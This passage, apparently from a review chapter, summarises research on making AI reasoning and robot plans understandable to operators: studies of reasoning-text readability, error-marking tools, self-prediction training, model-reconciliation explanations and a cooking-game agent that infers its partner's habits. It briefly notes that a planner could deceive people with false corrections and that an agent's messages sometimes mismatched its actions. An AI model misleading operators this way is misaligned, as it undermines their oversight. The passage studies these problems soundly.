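The average combines a score of 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on texts by Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues used only these two models because they needed ones that outsiders could run and edit. The two scores differ too much for anyone to infer how readable another company's reasoning text would be.

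The problems were also easy. All 15 came from a collection of school arithmetic, and both models solved every one. A model might depend on its written steps differently when it plans a large software change.

Deleting one sentence at a time can miss a fact the model used if that fact appears in several places. Another problem concerns sheep in three cities. The target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants chose an earlier sentence that says Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The test marks this choice as wrong because the same fact appears again just before the target, so deleting the earlier sentence makes no difference. The model may well have used the fact. However, the instructions did tell participants that all the other sentences would stay.

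The test also measures what the model writes next, rather than its final answer. Removing sentence C from the sprint example changes the order of the facts, but James's total is probably still 540 metres. The experiment is good evidence that people can't work out how a reasoning text was produced just by reading it. It doesn't show that they would miss a wrong number or a false assumption in the text, which is often what an operator wants to find.

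### An editable tree

Operators also have to be willing to read the text. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper in which one small reasoning model writes more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on an average mathematics question. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of its 16 participants, all regular users of AI chatbots, rarely or never looked at the reasoning text.

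Pang and colleagues built Hippo, which displays a model's reasoning text as a tree of topics. A language model, GPT-4o, sorts the text into the tree and looks for points where the answer depends on something about the user. Hippo then stops and asks her about it, so a travel question might lead it to ask about her budget. She can add, edit or delete any branch, and the reasoning model writes its answer from the edited text.

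Each participant worked on one everyday dilemma with Hippo and another with a comparison system that showed the reasoning as plain, editable text. In one dilemma, ageing parents are losing control of their finances but refuse help. Participants then rated both systems from 1 to 7.

Average ratings rose from 4.19 with plain text to 5.75 with Hippo for control, from 5.19 to 6.44 for making sense of the topics, and from 4.69 to 6.25 for awareness of the model's assumptions. Satisfaction with the answer, useful insights and willingness to use the system in future did not improve significantly. All of these are participants' opinions of their own understanding. Pang and colleagues did not test whether participants could identify an assumption or predict how an edit would change the answer.

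Participants seldom edited the tree unless Hippo prompted them with a question. One participant said of the plain-text version that they knew editing was possible but not where to start. Seven of the 16 felt more cautious about the final answer with Hippo, and seven felt less cautious, some because they had helped shape the reasoning.

Hippo also highlights the branches that relate to each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o chooses these links by comparing meanings, without testing whether a branch affects the answer. The highlighting could therefore encourage the mistake readers made in the sprint example, where the sentence with the matching number had no effect. Deleting a branch and generating the answer again would give the user better evidence.

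### Blocks and a timeline

ReTrace leaves the reasoning text unchanged but groups it into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. A language model labels and summarizes each phase. The reader sees the phases as nested blocks or along a timeline, and can open any phase to read the original text.

Felder and colleagues tested both layouts against plain text with 18 people from various academic fields. Each participant worked through three reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1, one in each layout and one in plain text. The texts covered a reading question about a medieval war, a simple sum and a logic puzzle about four houses. The table gives medians, except for the two counts of participants.

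| Measure | Plain text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the text was checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Participants who found where the model became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Participants who judged the answer correctly (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |
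| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The nested blocks significantly reduced workload and participants' error in estimating how much of the reasoning was checking. Both layouts displayed that share on the screen, so the smaller error is limited evidence of comprehension. The better summaries are stronger evidence, because two researchers graded them without knowing which layout each participant had used. Participants took about the same time with every layout.

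Participants were no better at telling whether the model's answer was right with ReTrace than with plain text. The problems were so easy that almost everyone judged the answer correctly with plain text, which left little room for improvement. ReTrace might help more with difficult problems, but we can't tell from this study.

Preferences were much more one-sided than performance. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the two visual layouts, and the median usefulness rating was 8 out of 10 for the visual layouts and 4 for plain text. Participants rated the timeline the easiest to use, yet fewer people using it than using plain text found the point where the model became confident.

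The layouts showed that most of the steps in two of the three texts went into checking and refining (88% in one of them), which is hard to notice in a long text. One participant realized that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. A user could reasonably read the rest less closely. But Felder and colleagues don't claim that the text accurately describes the model's computation, and a clearer layout can't make it accurate.

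### Marking likely errors

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that shows an operator where reasoning text may contain mistakes. It splits the text into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim. It compares factual claims with web sources. For logical steps, a language model identifies the premises and translates them into formulas, and a solver (a program that tests whether formulas are consistent) checks whether the conclusion follows. The display marks suspect sentences in red and draws lines from them to later steps that build on them.

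The researchers tested the ReasonDiag detector on 13 reasoning texts in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. Its recall, the share of real errors it marked, was 0.801. Its precision, the share of marked sentences that were wrong, was 0.306. A simple prompt to GPT-5 had a lower recall of 0.658 but a higher precision of 0.432. In a text with ten errors, ReasonDiag would find about eight and raise 18 false alarms, while the simple prompt would find six or seven and raise about nine.

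The designers accepted the false alarms to miss fewer errors. ReasonDiag marks a factual claim even when the web search finds nothing about it, and marks a logical step if it leaves any assumption unstated. This suits someone investigating a wrong answer, who would otherwise have to search the whole text. But a user who only wants to approve a command would soon tire of more than two false alarms for each real error.

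Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine two incorrect solutions. One participant, a mathematics student, traced the wrong answer in a 97-step text to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Another noticed that the model had marked a baseball statistic as uncertain but later used it as fact.

Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.06 for diagnosing them, but the study had no comparison group and didn't report how many errors people found. The two cases show that the tool can help someone find a cause, but not that it helps people find causes more often or faster than plain text does. The red lines also depend on a language model's judgement of which premises support which conclusions, so they don't prove that the marked error produced the answer.

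### Training a model to describe its own computation

Better layouts don't change how faithful the text is. Some researchers have instead trained models to answer questions about what affects their output. The researchers can check an answer by changing a possible influence and seeing how the output responds.

Li and colleagues used two such changes. In the first, called activation patching, they replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a different prompt. For example, while the model was completing a sentence about the country whose capital is Paris, they might insert a state from the same sentence about Rome. The trained model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In the second, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and the model had to make the same prediction about its answer. The researchers made each change after the model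 had made its prediction, and counted the prediction as correct only if both parts were right.

| Model predicting the behaviour of Qwen3-8B | Changed internal state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although its answer changed in about half of them. A designer therefore can't expect a useful account just by asking an ordinary model what influenced it. Even after training, about one in six predictions about hints was wrong. Li and colleagues warn that people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

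The trained model is also a modified copy that describes the original, so if a company deployed the copy, the descriptions might not fit it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some reassurance. It reports that models trained in a similar way described their own current behaviour better than the behaviour in their training examples, even though nobody had updated those examples.

Hints are convenient for testing because researchers know in advance what to remove, but in practice anything in the prompt could cause a mistake. Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and had an AI agent investigate each case by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program. When the agent renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake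 appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

The researchers then trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including cases from a different source of prompts and the older hint test. Training them to explain a behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Such an explanation could point out a cause the operator hadn't thought of, whereas a yes-or-no prediction helps her only if she already suspects the cause.

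Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. None helped another AI agent predict which edits would matter, although such tools had been useful on models that researchers had trained to hide something.

It is still unclear whether these models draw on their own internal state. Li and colleagues think they do, because Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help to predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a very simple predictor that sees only the input did as well as the models themselves in the tests it examined, so good predictions may not require access to the model's internal state.

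An operator can use an accurate prediction whichever explanation is right. But she lacks evidence that people make better decisions with these descriptions, because models made the predictions in these studies. A person could still misread an accurate description, as the participants in the deletion test misread the reasoning text.

### What to put on the screen

It is usually best to show no reasoning text for routine approvals. A user who has to approve a command needs to know what it will change, which files it affects and whether she can undo it. She can check these facts directly. A persuasive account of why the agent chose the command takes longer to read and may make her less likely to check them.

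A short summary during an agent's long task lets the user correct a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it. The summary should list assumptions, such as "the old file format is no longer needed", and include questions about those that only the user can settle. Hippo's participants responded to questions but rarely found things to edit on their own. Each item should link to the original passage, because the model that writes the summary can also make mistakes.

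A structured view suits someone who is investigating a failure and has time to explore the reasoning text. ReTrace's nested blocks are a reasonable starting point for the layout, and error marks like ReasonDiag's can help that person decide where to begin. The designer should label those marks as possible errors and show the evidence beside each one.

The raw text is mainly for developers and auditors. They should keep it even if operators never see it, because they may need the exact wording to reproduce a failure. They can also test an explanation instead of trusting their reading of the text. If the coding agent appears to have copied its change from a comment, they can run the task 20 times with the comment and 20 times without it. If the agent makes the same change just as often without the comment, the comment probably wasn't the reason.

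## Explaining a plan by correcting what the operator believes

A transparency display or a reasoning text gives every operator the same account of the machine, whatever she already believes, but often she lacks only one fact. An operator who mistakes the delivery robot's detour for a malfunction may need to hear only about the kerb limit. A robot that estimates her beliefs can pick out that fact.

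Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into a problem that a planner can solve. They treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the operator's mental model, chosen to make the robot's plan look right to her.

### One task, two models

The robot plans with its own model, $M^R$, while the operator judges the plan with her mental model of the robot, $M^R_h$. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the lowest cost that any plan has there. A plan that can't work in a model has an infinite cost in it. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the best one in its own model, but it looks wrong to the operator if she can think of a cheaper one:

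$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad\text{but}\quad C(\pi^*, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h}$$

Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel from a hospital's entrance to a ward. The three possible routes take 4, 6 and 9 minutes. The operator's map is out of date in four places.

| | Operator's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor A, on the 4-minute route | Open | Blocked |
| Corridor B, on the 6-minute route | Open | Blocked |
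| Door, also on the 6-minute route | Locked | Unlocked |
| Corridor C, on the 9-minute route | Open | Open |
| Lift in another wing | Working | Out of order |

The robot takes the 9-minute route because it is the only one still open. The operator's map shows the 4-minute route as open, so she thinks the robot is wasting five minutes.

The robot could keep its best plan and tell her what is wrong with her map, but she would have to take in the corrections. Alternatively, it could choose an explicable plan, one she would expect, even if it costs the robot more. Such a plan has to work in $M^R$, and its cost in $M^R_h$ has to be close to $C^*_{M^R_h}$.

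The robot has no explicable plan in the hospital because it can't get through corridor A. If the corridor were only crowded, and the robot needed 12 minutes to get through, it could go that way. The operator would see the route she expected, but the parcel would arrive three minutes later than necessary and she would still believe that corridor A was quick.

### Which differences to mention

Let $\hat{M}$ be the operator's model after she has accepted an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues call the explanation *complete* if she can then think of nothing better than the robot's plan:

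$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

They compare four kinds of explanation, which come out differently on the hospital map.

| Explanation | What the robot tells the operator | Does the plan now look best? | Will it still look best if she learns more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Nothing | No | No |
| Minimally complete | Corridor A is blocked | Yes | Not always |
| Minimally monotonic | Corridors A and B are blocked | Yes | Yes |
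| Model patch | All four differences | Yes | Yes |

A plan patch corrects only what the operator believes about the steps in the plan. Her map of the 9-minute route is already right, so the robot has nothing to correct and the plan still looks bad to her. A model patch lists every difference between her model and the robot's, including the broken lift, which is irrelevant to the parcel.

The minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that is complete. Once the operator knows that corridor A is blocked, she agrees with the robot, because she thinks a locked door closes the 6-minute route. But the door is not locked, and if a nurse later tells her so, she will think the 6-minute route is open and the robot's choice will look wrong again.

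A monotonic explanation stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the operator learns about later. The shortest one here mentions both blocked corridors. It can leave out the door because the 6-minute route is closed either way.

The minimally complete explanation is enough for an operator approving a single delivery. An operator who will supervise the robot all week would be better off with the monotonic explanation, because the minimally complete one leaves her with a false belief about the 6-minute route. She might send the next robot that way as soon as she found the door open.

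The differences can also concern what the robot can do. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this can't see why Fetch tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate step for that, and the plan will look wrong again.

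One monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. This doesn't include the minimally complete explanation, so a designer can't always start with the shorter explanation and add to it later. In this case, however, telling the operator that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso would also work, and would let the robot give the shorter explanation first.

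### Searching for the shortest explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues find a minimally complete explanation by searching through possible versions of the operator's model:

1. Start with the estimate of what she believes now and an empty list of corrections.
2. Find the best plan in that model. If the robot's plan is just as good, stop and give her the list.
3. Otherwise, make every possible single correction to the model, and put each corrected version in a queue.
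4. Take a version with the fewest corrections from the queue and go back to step 2.

The search tries shorter lists of corrections before longer ones, so the first list that works is as short as possible. To save time, it begins with corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan the operator would currently expect. In the hospital, the operator expects the robot to use corridor A, so the search tries the correction about corridor A first and succeeds on the second model it tests. Without this rule, it might have tried corrections about the door, corridor B and the lift first.

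The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and works backwards to find the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned. Reopening corridor A on the robot's map makes the 4-minute route available, so the robot has to mention that corridor. The door is unlocked on this map, so reopening corridor B makes the 6-minute route available, and the robot has to mention that corridor too. Locking the door or repairing the lift changes nothing, so the robot can leave out both.

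Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Without this rule, the search could return a false statement that makes the plan look good, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could deceive people this way. The rule prevents deliberate falsehoods, but it doesn't help if the robot's map is wrong.

The explanation gets shorter by an amount that depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the robot's model and used the result to stand in for the person's. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each between the two models, two or three corrections were enough. Four planetary rover problems, also with ten differences each, needed one or two corrections, but four logistics problems with five differences each needed four or five.

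Every test in step 2 requires solving a complete planning problem, and each additional difference doubles the number of possible lists. A quicker version of the search replaces the test with three simpler checks. First, the plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either the plan must have a lower cost there than it had before the corrections, or the plan the operator expected must no longer work. Third, every action must produce something that a later step or the goal needs. In two of the logistics problems, this version returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five, so the operator could still have found a better plan.

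The definition of completeness also assumes that the operator can plan as well as the robot. After hearing about corridor A, she must work out herself that the 9-minute route is now the best, which she might not manage on a large map. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting her name the alternative she has in mind. If she asks, "Why not corridor A?", the robot only has to show that its plan is at least as good as the route through corridor A, rather than every possible route.

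Operators may also want to know why the machine can't do a task at all. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends model reconciliation to such cases, for machines whose plans combine separate actions with continuous quantities such as speed.

### How people explain a plan to someone with the wrong map

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) compared these explanations with the ones people give. In the first study, 22 students played a robot in a damaged building. Each student saw the real map with a planned route, next to a teammate's out-of-date map. They had to mark corrections on the teammate's map to convince them that the route would work and was the best available. Each student explained 12 routes.

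Twelve of the students had no other instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as they could, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the first group may have marked every difference because the maps had few of them and there was no time limit. People can evidently find the shortest explanation when they have a reason to, but they don't give it by default.

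Most students agreed that the corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were enough, and many added notes in their own words. Some compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative. Others left out facts that the teammate would discover by watching. If she sees the robot go through a corridor marked as blocked, nobody has to tell her that it is open. Such facts can be left out of an explanation given afterwards, but not when she has to approve the route in advance.

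### Whether the corrections help people judge a plan

In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. They saw 12 maps, each with a route proposed by the robot, and knew that the robot's map might differ from theirs. They had to decide whether each route was the best one or merely one that worked. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections on their map, or skip to the next map.

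Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, though every route was possible.

Participants who asked for an explanation then judged most of the routes correctly, whether they received a minimally complete explanation or a full list of differences. Some participants received a version of the plan patch. On several maps, it could show only that the route worked, and they generally recognized this too. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

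It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the explanations, because no group had to judge the routes without them. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "best", so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored perfectly on those maps. The plan patches are better evidence, because the right answer varied and participants had to notice what the corrections did not settle.

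The robot's map was also always right, so the study can't show whether people would reject a bad route that came with a convincing but mistaken correction, as appropriate reliance requires. Both samples were small and young, and the two models differed only in the map. A blocked corridor is easy to draw and understand, but a missing precondition, such as Fetch's tucked arm, may not be. Chakraborti and colleagues left monotonic explanations out of the study, so it doesn't show how well people do over a series of related tasks.

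### Doing what the operator expects

An explicable plan should make an explanation unnecessary. In the second study, participants asked for an explanation much less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but they still asked for one about a third of the time.

The scoring helps to explain this. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, and participants lost 5 points for requesting an explanation, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than about seven percentage points. Even a participant who was 90% sure had good reason to ask. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people are not perfect planners, so someone may not see that a route is the best one on her own map.

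Participants also differed in how readily they asked about routes that looked wrong. They seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other. The researchers suggest that a robot should learn which kind of person it is working with.

A robot can combine the two approaches by meeting the operator's expectations partway and explaining what remains. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan $\pi$ and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ together. The plan has to be the best one in the operator's corrected model, and among such pairs the robot minimizes

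$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R}\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections and the second term is the extra cost of the plan to the robot. The weight $\alpha$ sets how many corrections one unit of extra cost is worth. If $\alpha$ is high, the robot takes its own best route and explains it, while at zero it accepts any extra cost to keep the explanation as short as possible.

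The researchers demonstrated this with a robot in a partly collapsed building. The commander expected it to use a passage that was now blocked. The robot's best route went through gaps left by fallen walls, and explaining it required three corrections to her beliefs: the passage was blocked, and two new openings were clear. Clearing rubble from another corridor would take more effort but require only the correction about the blocked passage. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations required some explanation, because the one she expected was impossible.

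Suppose clearing the rubble takes four extra minutes. The best route then scores 3 and the rubble route scores $1 + 4\alpha$, so the two are equal at $\alpha = 0.5$. If a minute is worth less than half a correction, as it might be over a bad radio link, the robot should clear the rubble. Otherwise it should take the best route and explain the three changes.

The averages from the 2018 study show how the costs moved.

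| Kind of plan | Corrections in the explanation | Cost of the plan to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | None | 16 |

Moving from the robot's best plan to a balanced one removes 1.5 corrections from the explanation and adds 3 units to the plan's cost. Removing the last correction adds another 7.5 units. On these figures, a short explanation is a much better trade-off than none. However, the three rows don't all come from the same maps, so some of the difference may be due to the maps.

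The balanced plan also had no visible benefit for participants, who asked for explanations about as often as they did with the robot's best plan. Both plans looked wrong on their map until they saw the corrections. The formula includes only the robot's costs, and Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the effort of understanding a correction or checking an unfamiliar route. If the operator has to ask anyway, and two or three corrections are hardly more work for her than one, the robot might as well take its best route.

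### The order of the corrections

People start to revise their own plan before an explanation is finished. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two friends planning a shopping trip. One says that her car is ready and that the rain will stop soon, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday.

The same thing can happen in the hospital if the robot lists all its differences. Suppose it mentions corridor A, then the door, then corridor B. The operator switches from the 4-minute route to the 9-minute one, then to the 6-minute one, then back to the 9-minute one. If the robot mentions both blocked corridors before the door, she changes her mind only once.

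Zakershahrak and colleagues trained a model on explanations people had given, to learn which order people prefer. The preferences depended strongly on how the listener's plan changed during the explanation. They report that in tests based on a scavenger hunt and an escape room, explanations in the learned order improved people's performance and reduced their mental effort. A designer can use the basic idea without training a model, by choosing the order that changes the operator's expected plan the fewest times.

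### When the machine does not know what the operator believes

All these methods need a model of the operator's beliefs, which the robot doesn't have in practice. In the 2018 studies, the researchers knew exactly what participants believed about the building because they had given them the map. A real operator may have heard about corridor A from a colleague, and the robot would then tell her something she already knows. It would also leave out any fact that its model wrongly lists as known to her.

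When the robot is unsure about only a few of the operator's beliefs, it can look for an explanation that works whether or not she holds them. Sreedharan and colleagues measure an explanation's *robustness*, the total probability of the possible models in which it is complete. Suppose the robot is certain that the operator thinks both corridors are open, but is only 70% sure that she thinks the door is locked. Telling her about corridor A has a robustness of 0.7, because it fails if she knows that the door is unlocked. Telling her about corridor B as well raises the robustness to 1.

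The robot can check its plan on two maps instead of on every combination of beliefs. The easiest map she might have in mind has every doubtful door and corridor open, and the hardest has all of them closed. If the plan is the best one on the easiest map and still possible on the hardest, it is the best on every map in between, because closing doors and corridors never makes an alternative route shorter, and the robot's own route stays open.

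An explanation that covers every possibility often includes things the operator already knows. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest asking her first and explaining only what her answer calls for. Asking would help if one answer could spare her a long list, but it isn't worth doing for the hospital door, since she can learn that corridor B is blocked as quickly as she can answer a question.

*On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) starts with no model of the person. Its robot proposes a plan, and the person can accept it, say that she already knew a correction, say why she thinks the plan won't work or offer a more efficient plan. In one example, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have the blue one on top. The robot's four-step plan is to lift the red block off, put it down, pick up the blue block and place it on the red one.

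The person replies that the robot needs only one step, placing the blue block on the red one. The robot infers that she doesn't know it must be holding a block before it can place it, and corrects her. She then proposes two steps, picking up the blue block and placing it. The robot tells her that it can't pick up a block that has another one on top, and she accepts the original plan. She is still wrong about how the robot lifts one block off another, but this doesn't affect the current task, and the robot will discover the error only if a later task depends on it.

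Ho and Tran ran the method on 12 planning problems, each with six kinds of difference between the models, with another program playing the person. The dialogues took one to seven rounds. The method assumes that both sides are truthful, use the same terms and understand each other perfectly. It also requires the person to find her own best plan in each round, which is demanding for an operator with other work to do. An operator would more realistically ask "Why not corridor A?", which reveals the same belief.

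Designers can also avoid writing down anyone's beliefs. In a method that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, people see the steps of a plan alongside various facts about the robot and label whether each step makes sense. A program learns to predict these labels. The robot then searches for the set of facts that takes the least effort to communicate and with which the program predicts every step will make sense. This works only if the eventual operator thinks much like the people who supplied the labels, and a new operator may not.

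If the robot has neither labels nor an earlier conversation to draw on, it can assume that the operator hasn't considered certain facts. When she proposes an alternative plan, the robot tells her the fewest facts needed to show why that plan would fail. A machine could also infer her beliefs from what she does.

### Guessing the difference with a language model

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to guess where the two models differ. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. The person asks in ordinary words why the robot can't do something, such as grasp "the greenish cup". The language model picks out the object and the action, and the software looks for them in the robot's records:

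1. If the robot doesn't know this kind of object, it says so.
2. If the action is possible after all, it tells the person that.
3. If it knows the object but hasn't detected one nearby, it explains that it can't see it.
4. If a precondition is missing, it names the precondition. Otherwise it says that it hasn't learned the action.

The operator's question shows that she expects the action to be possible, so the system only has to find the first record that contradicts this expectation. It never builds a full model of her, which makes its task easier than the one Chakraborti and colleagues set themselves. The system explains why a single action is unavailable, but not why one plan is better than another, which Besch and colleagues leave to future work.

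They tested it on 40 recorded scenes, three times each. It explained missing objects correctly every time and missing preconditions 79% of the time. Many of the errors came from names that made sense only to the robot's engineers, such as the Ikea product name for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse with the camera image but without the robot's records.

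One of the researchers graded the answers, and so did the language model that had produced them. The two agreed closely, but neither grader was independent. The researchers also operated the real robot themselves. They have not yet tested whether the robot's intended users understand it better or recover from problems faster.

Unlike the earlier methods, this one allows for the robot being wrong. If the robot says it can't open the microwave because the door is already open, the person can answer that it is closed, and the software updates its record. If the robot has missed an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view, though only 78% of its replies at this stage were correct. If that doesn't work, the person can have the object added to the robot's world model.

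A coding agent could explain itself in a similar way. Suppose a user asks why it rewrote a function instead of updating a library. The agent could find in the project's records that the server runs an older version of the language, which the new library doesn't support. That fact may be all she needs, and she can check it herself. If she replies that someone upgraded the server last week, the agent should check the server's version before changing its record, because she could be wrong too.

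## Inferring what the person knows and intends while the work goes on

The hospital robot needed an estimate of the operator's beliefs before it could choose which ones to correct, and researchers usually supplied that estimate in advance. A machine can also build and revise a user model during the task by observing what a person does and reading what she writes.

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the human ability to infer what others believe, intend and feel. When a person and a machine each make such inferences about the other, researchers call it *mutual theory of mind*. The machine doesn't need a mind to do its part, which *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) describes as a statistical model that predicts human behaviour.

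### From a player's actions to the agent's next move

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for a cooking game based on Overcooked. A person and the agent each control a chef in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles, where they make burgers from bread, beef and lettuce before the orders expire. The burgers share ingredients, so a chef who fetches bread could be making any of them. Players earn 15 to 25 points for a correct burger and lose 10 for a wrong or missed one.

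The agent uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, in four steps.

| Step | What the language model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The whole game so far and the previous belief | Under 100 words on the player's habits and how to adapt to them |
| Behaviour guideline | The whole game so far, the latest belief and the previous guideline | Advice on how the agent should play better |
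| Policy | Recent events and the latest belief | Urgent actions and orders to complete first |
| Message | Recent events, the latest belief and the guideline | Fewer than ten words to the player, or nothing |

Each new belief builds on the last one. If $\mathcal{H}_{0:t}$ is the history of the game up to time $t$, belief number $n$ and guideline number $m$ are:

$$b^n = \text{LLM}(\mathcal{H}_{0:t_n},\, b^{n-1}) \qquad \mathcal{B}^m = \text{LLM}(\mathcal{H}_{0:t_m},\, b^n,\, \mathcal{B}^{m-1})$$

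The agent revises its belief every 75 time steps and runs the policy and message steps every 25. A message from the player also triggers a new message step.

The language model is too slow to choose every movement, so a state machine with fixed rules runs the chef by default, working on the order with the least time left. The language model only adds temporary instructions. Each urgent action has a condition, such as "if there is a fire", so that the agent ignores an instruction that arrives too late. Ordinary path-planning software then moves the chef.

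Suppose a player keeps chopping lettuce and fetching bread but leaves cooked beef in the pan. The agent records the belief that she prefers to prepare ingredients, and its guideline is to assemble and serve the burgers. In the policy step, it puts the beef burger first and sends the message "I will serve the BeefBurger", so she knows she can keep chopping.

The prompt for the belief step covers which orders the player completes first, how she handles several at once and which jobs she prefers, but not what she expects the agent to do. The resulting user model doesn't include an estimate of her mental model, so it can help the agent fit in with her but is unlikely to reveal that she has misunderstood the agent.

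### The shared-kitchen experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people from a university and excluded 12 for missing data or passive play, leaving 68 aged 18 to 34. Each person played three games with the belief step switched on and three with it switched off. They knew there were two agents, which wore different coloured hats, but not how the agents differed.

The researchers also divided the participants into four groups by who could send messages. Players who could send messages clicked ready-made buttons, most of which asked for an item. The table shows the average of each person's best score with each agent.

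| Who could send messages | Participants | Inference off | Inference on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Player only | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 |

Inference made no significant difference to the scores, but communication did. Teams without messages scored highest, about 15 points (the value of one lettuce burger) above teams with two-way messages, which scored lowest. Teams with two-way messages also had 0.77 more failures (missed orders, wrong deliveries and fires) than teams in which only the player could send messages.

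Participants said that sending messages added to their work and that it was hard to pay attention to the agent's messages. Most of them sent fewer than one message per game, so clicking the buttons can't have taken much time. Watching the message box, or wondering whether to use it, may have distracted them more. They could also see everything the agent did, which made messages less necessary. An operator who sees the delivery robot only as a dot on a map has less information about what it is doing.

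Some participants found the messages useful because they could skip a job the agent said it was doing. Others noticed that the agent's actions didn't match its messages. Zhang and colleagues suspect hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. The design could also cause a mismatch, because the message step doesn't receive the instructions the policy step has just produced. A designer could avoid this by generating each message from the action the agent is about to take.

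### Why the gain shrank with people

Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with a scripted partner that always followed the same rules. The agent averaged 115.5 points over ten games without inference and 136 over ten games with it. Scores varied widely from game to game, and a standard t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.12, so some or all of the gain could have been chance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless considered the result conclusive.

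Unlike a scripted partner, a person also adapts to the agent. If the agent keeps going for the beef, she can switch to lettuce, and the team then gains little if the agent also infers her plans. The agent updates its belief only about six times in a 500-step game, so she may also change her approach between updates.

The scoring may have hidden some of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues used each person's best game to reduce the effect of practice and unusually bad games, but this would miss the benefit of an agent that mainly prevented bad games. Either chef could also complete an order alone, so better coordination didn't always earn more points. With inference on, the agent's share of the work rose by only two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also write that inference reduced failures of cooperation, but they give no figure.

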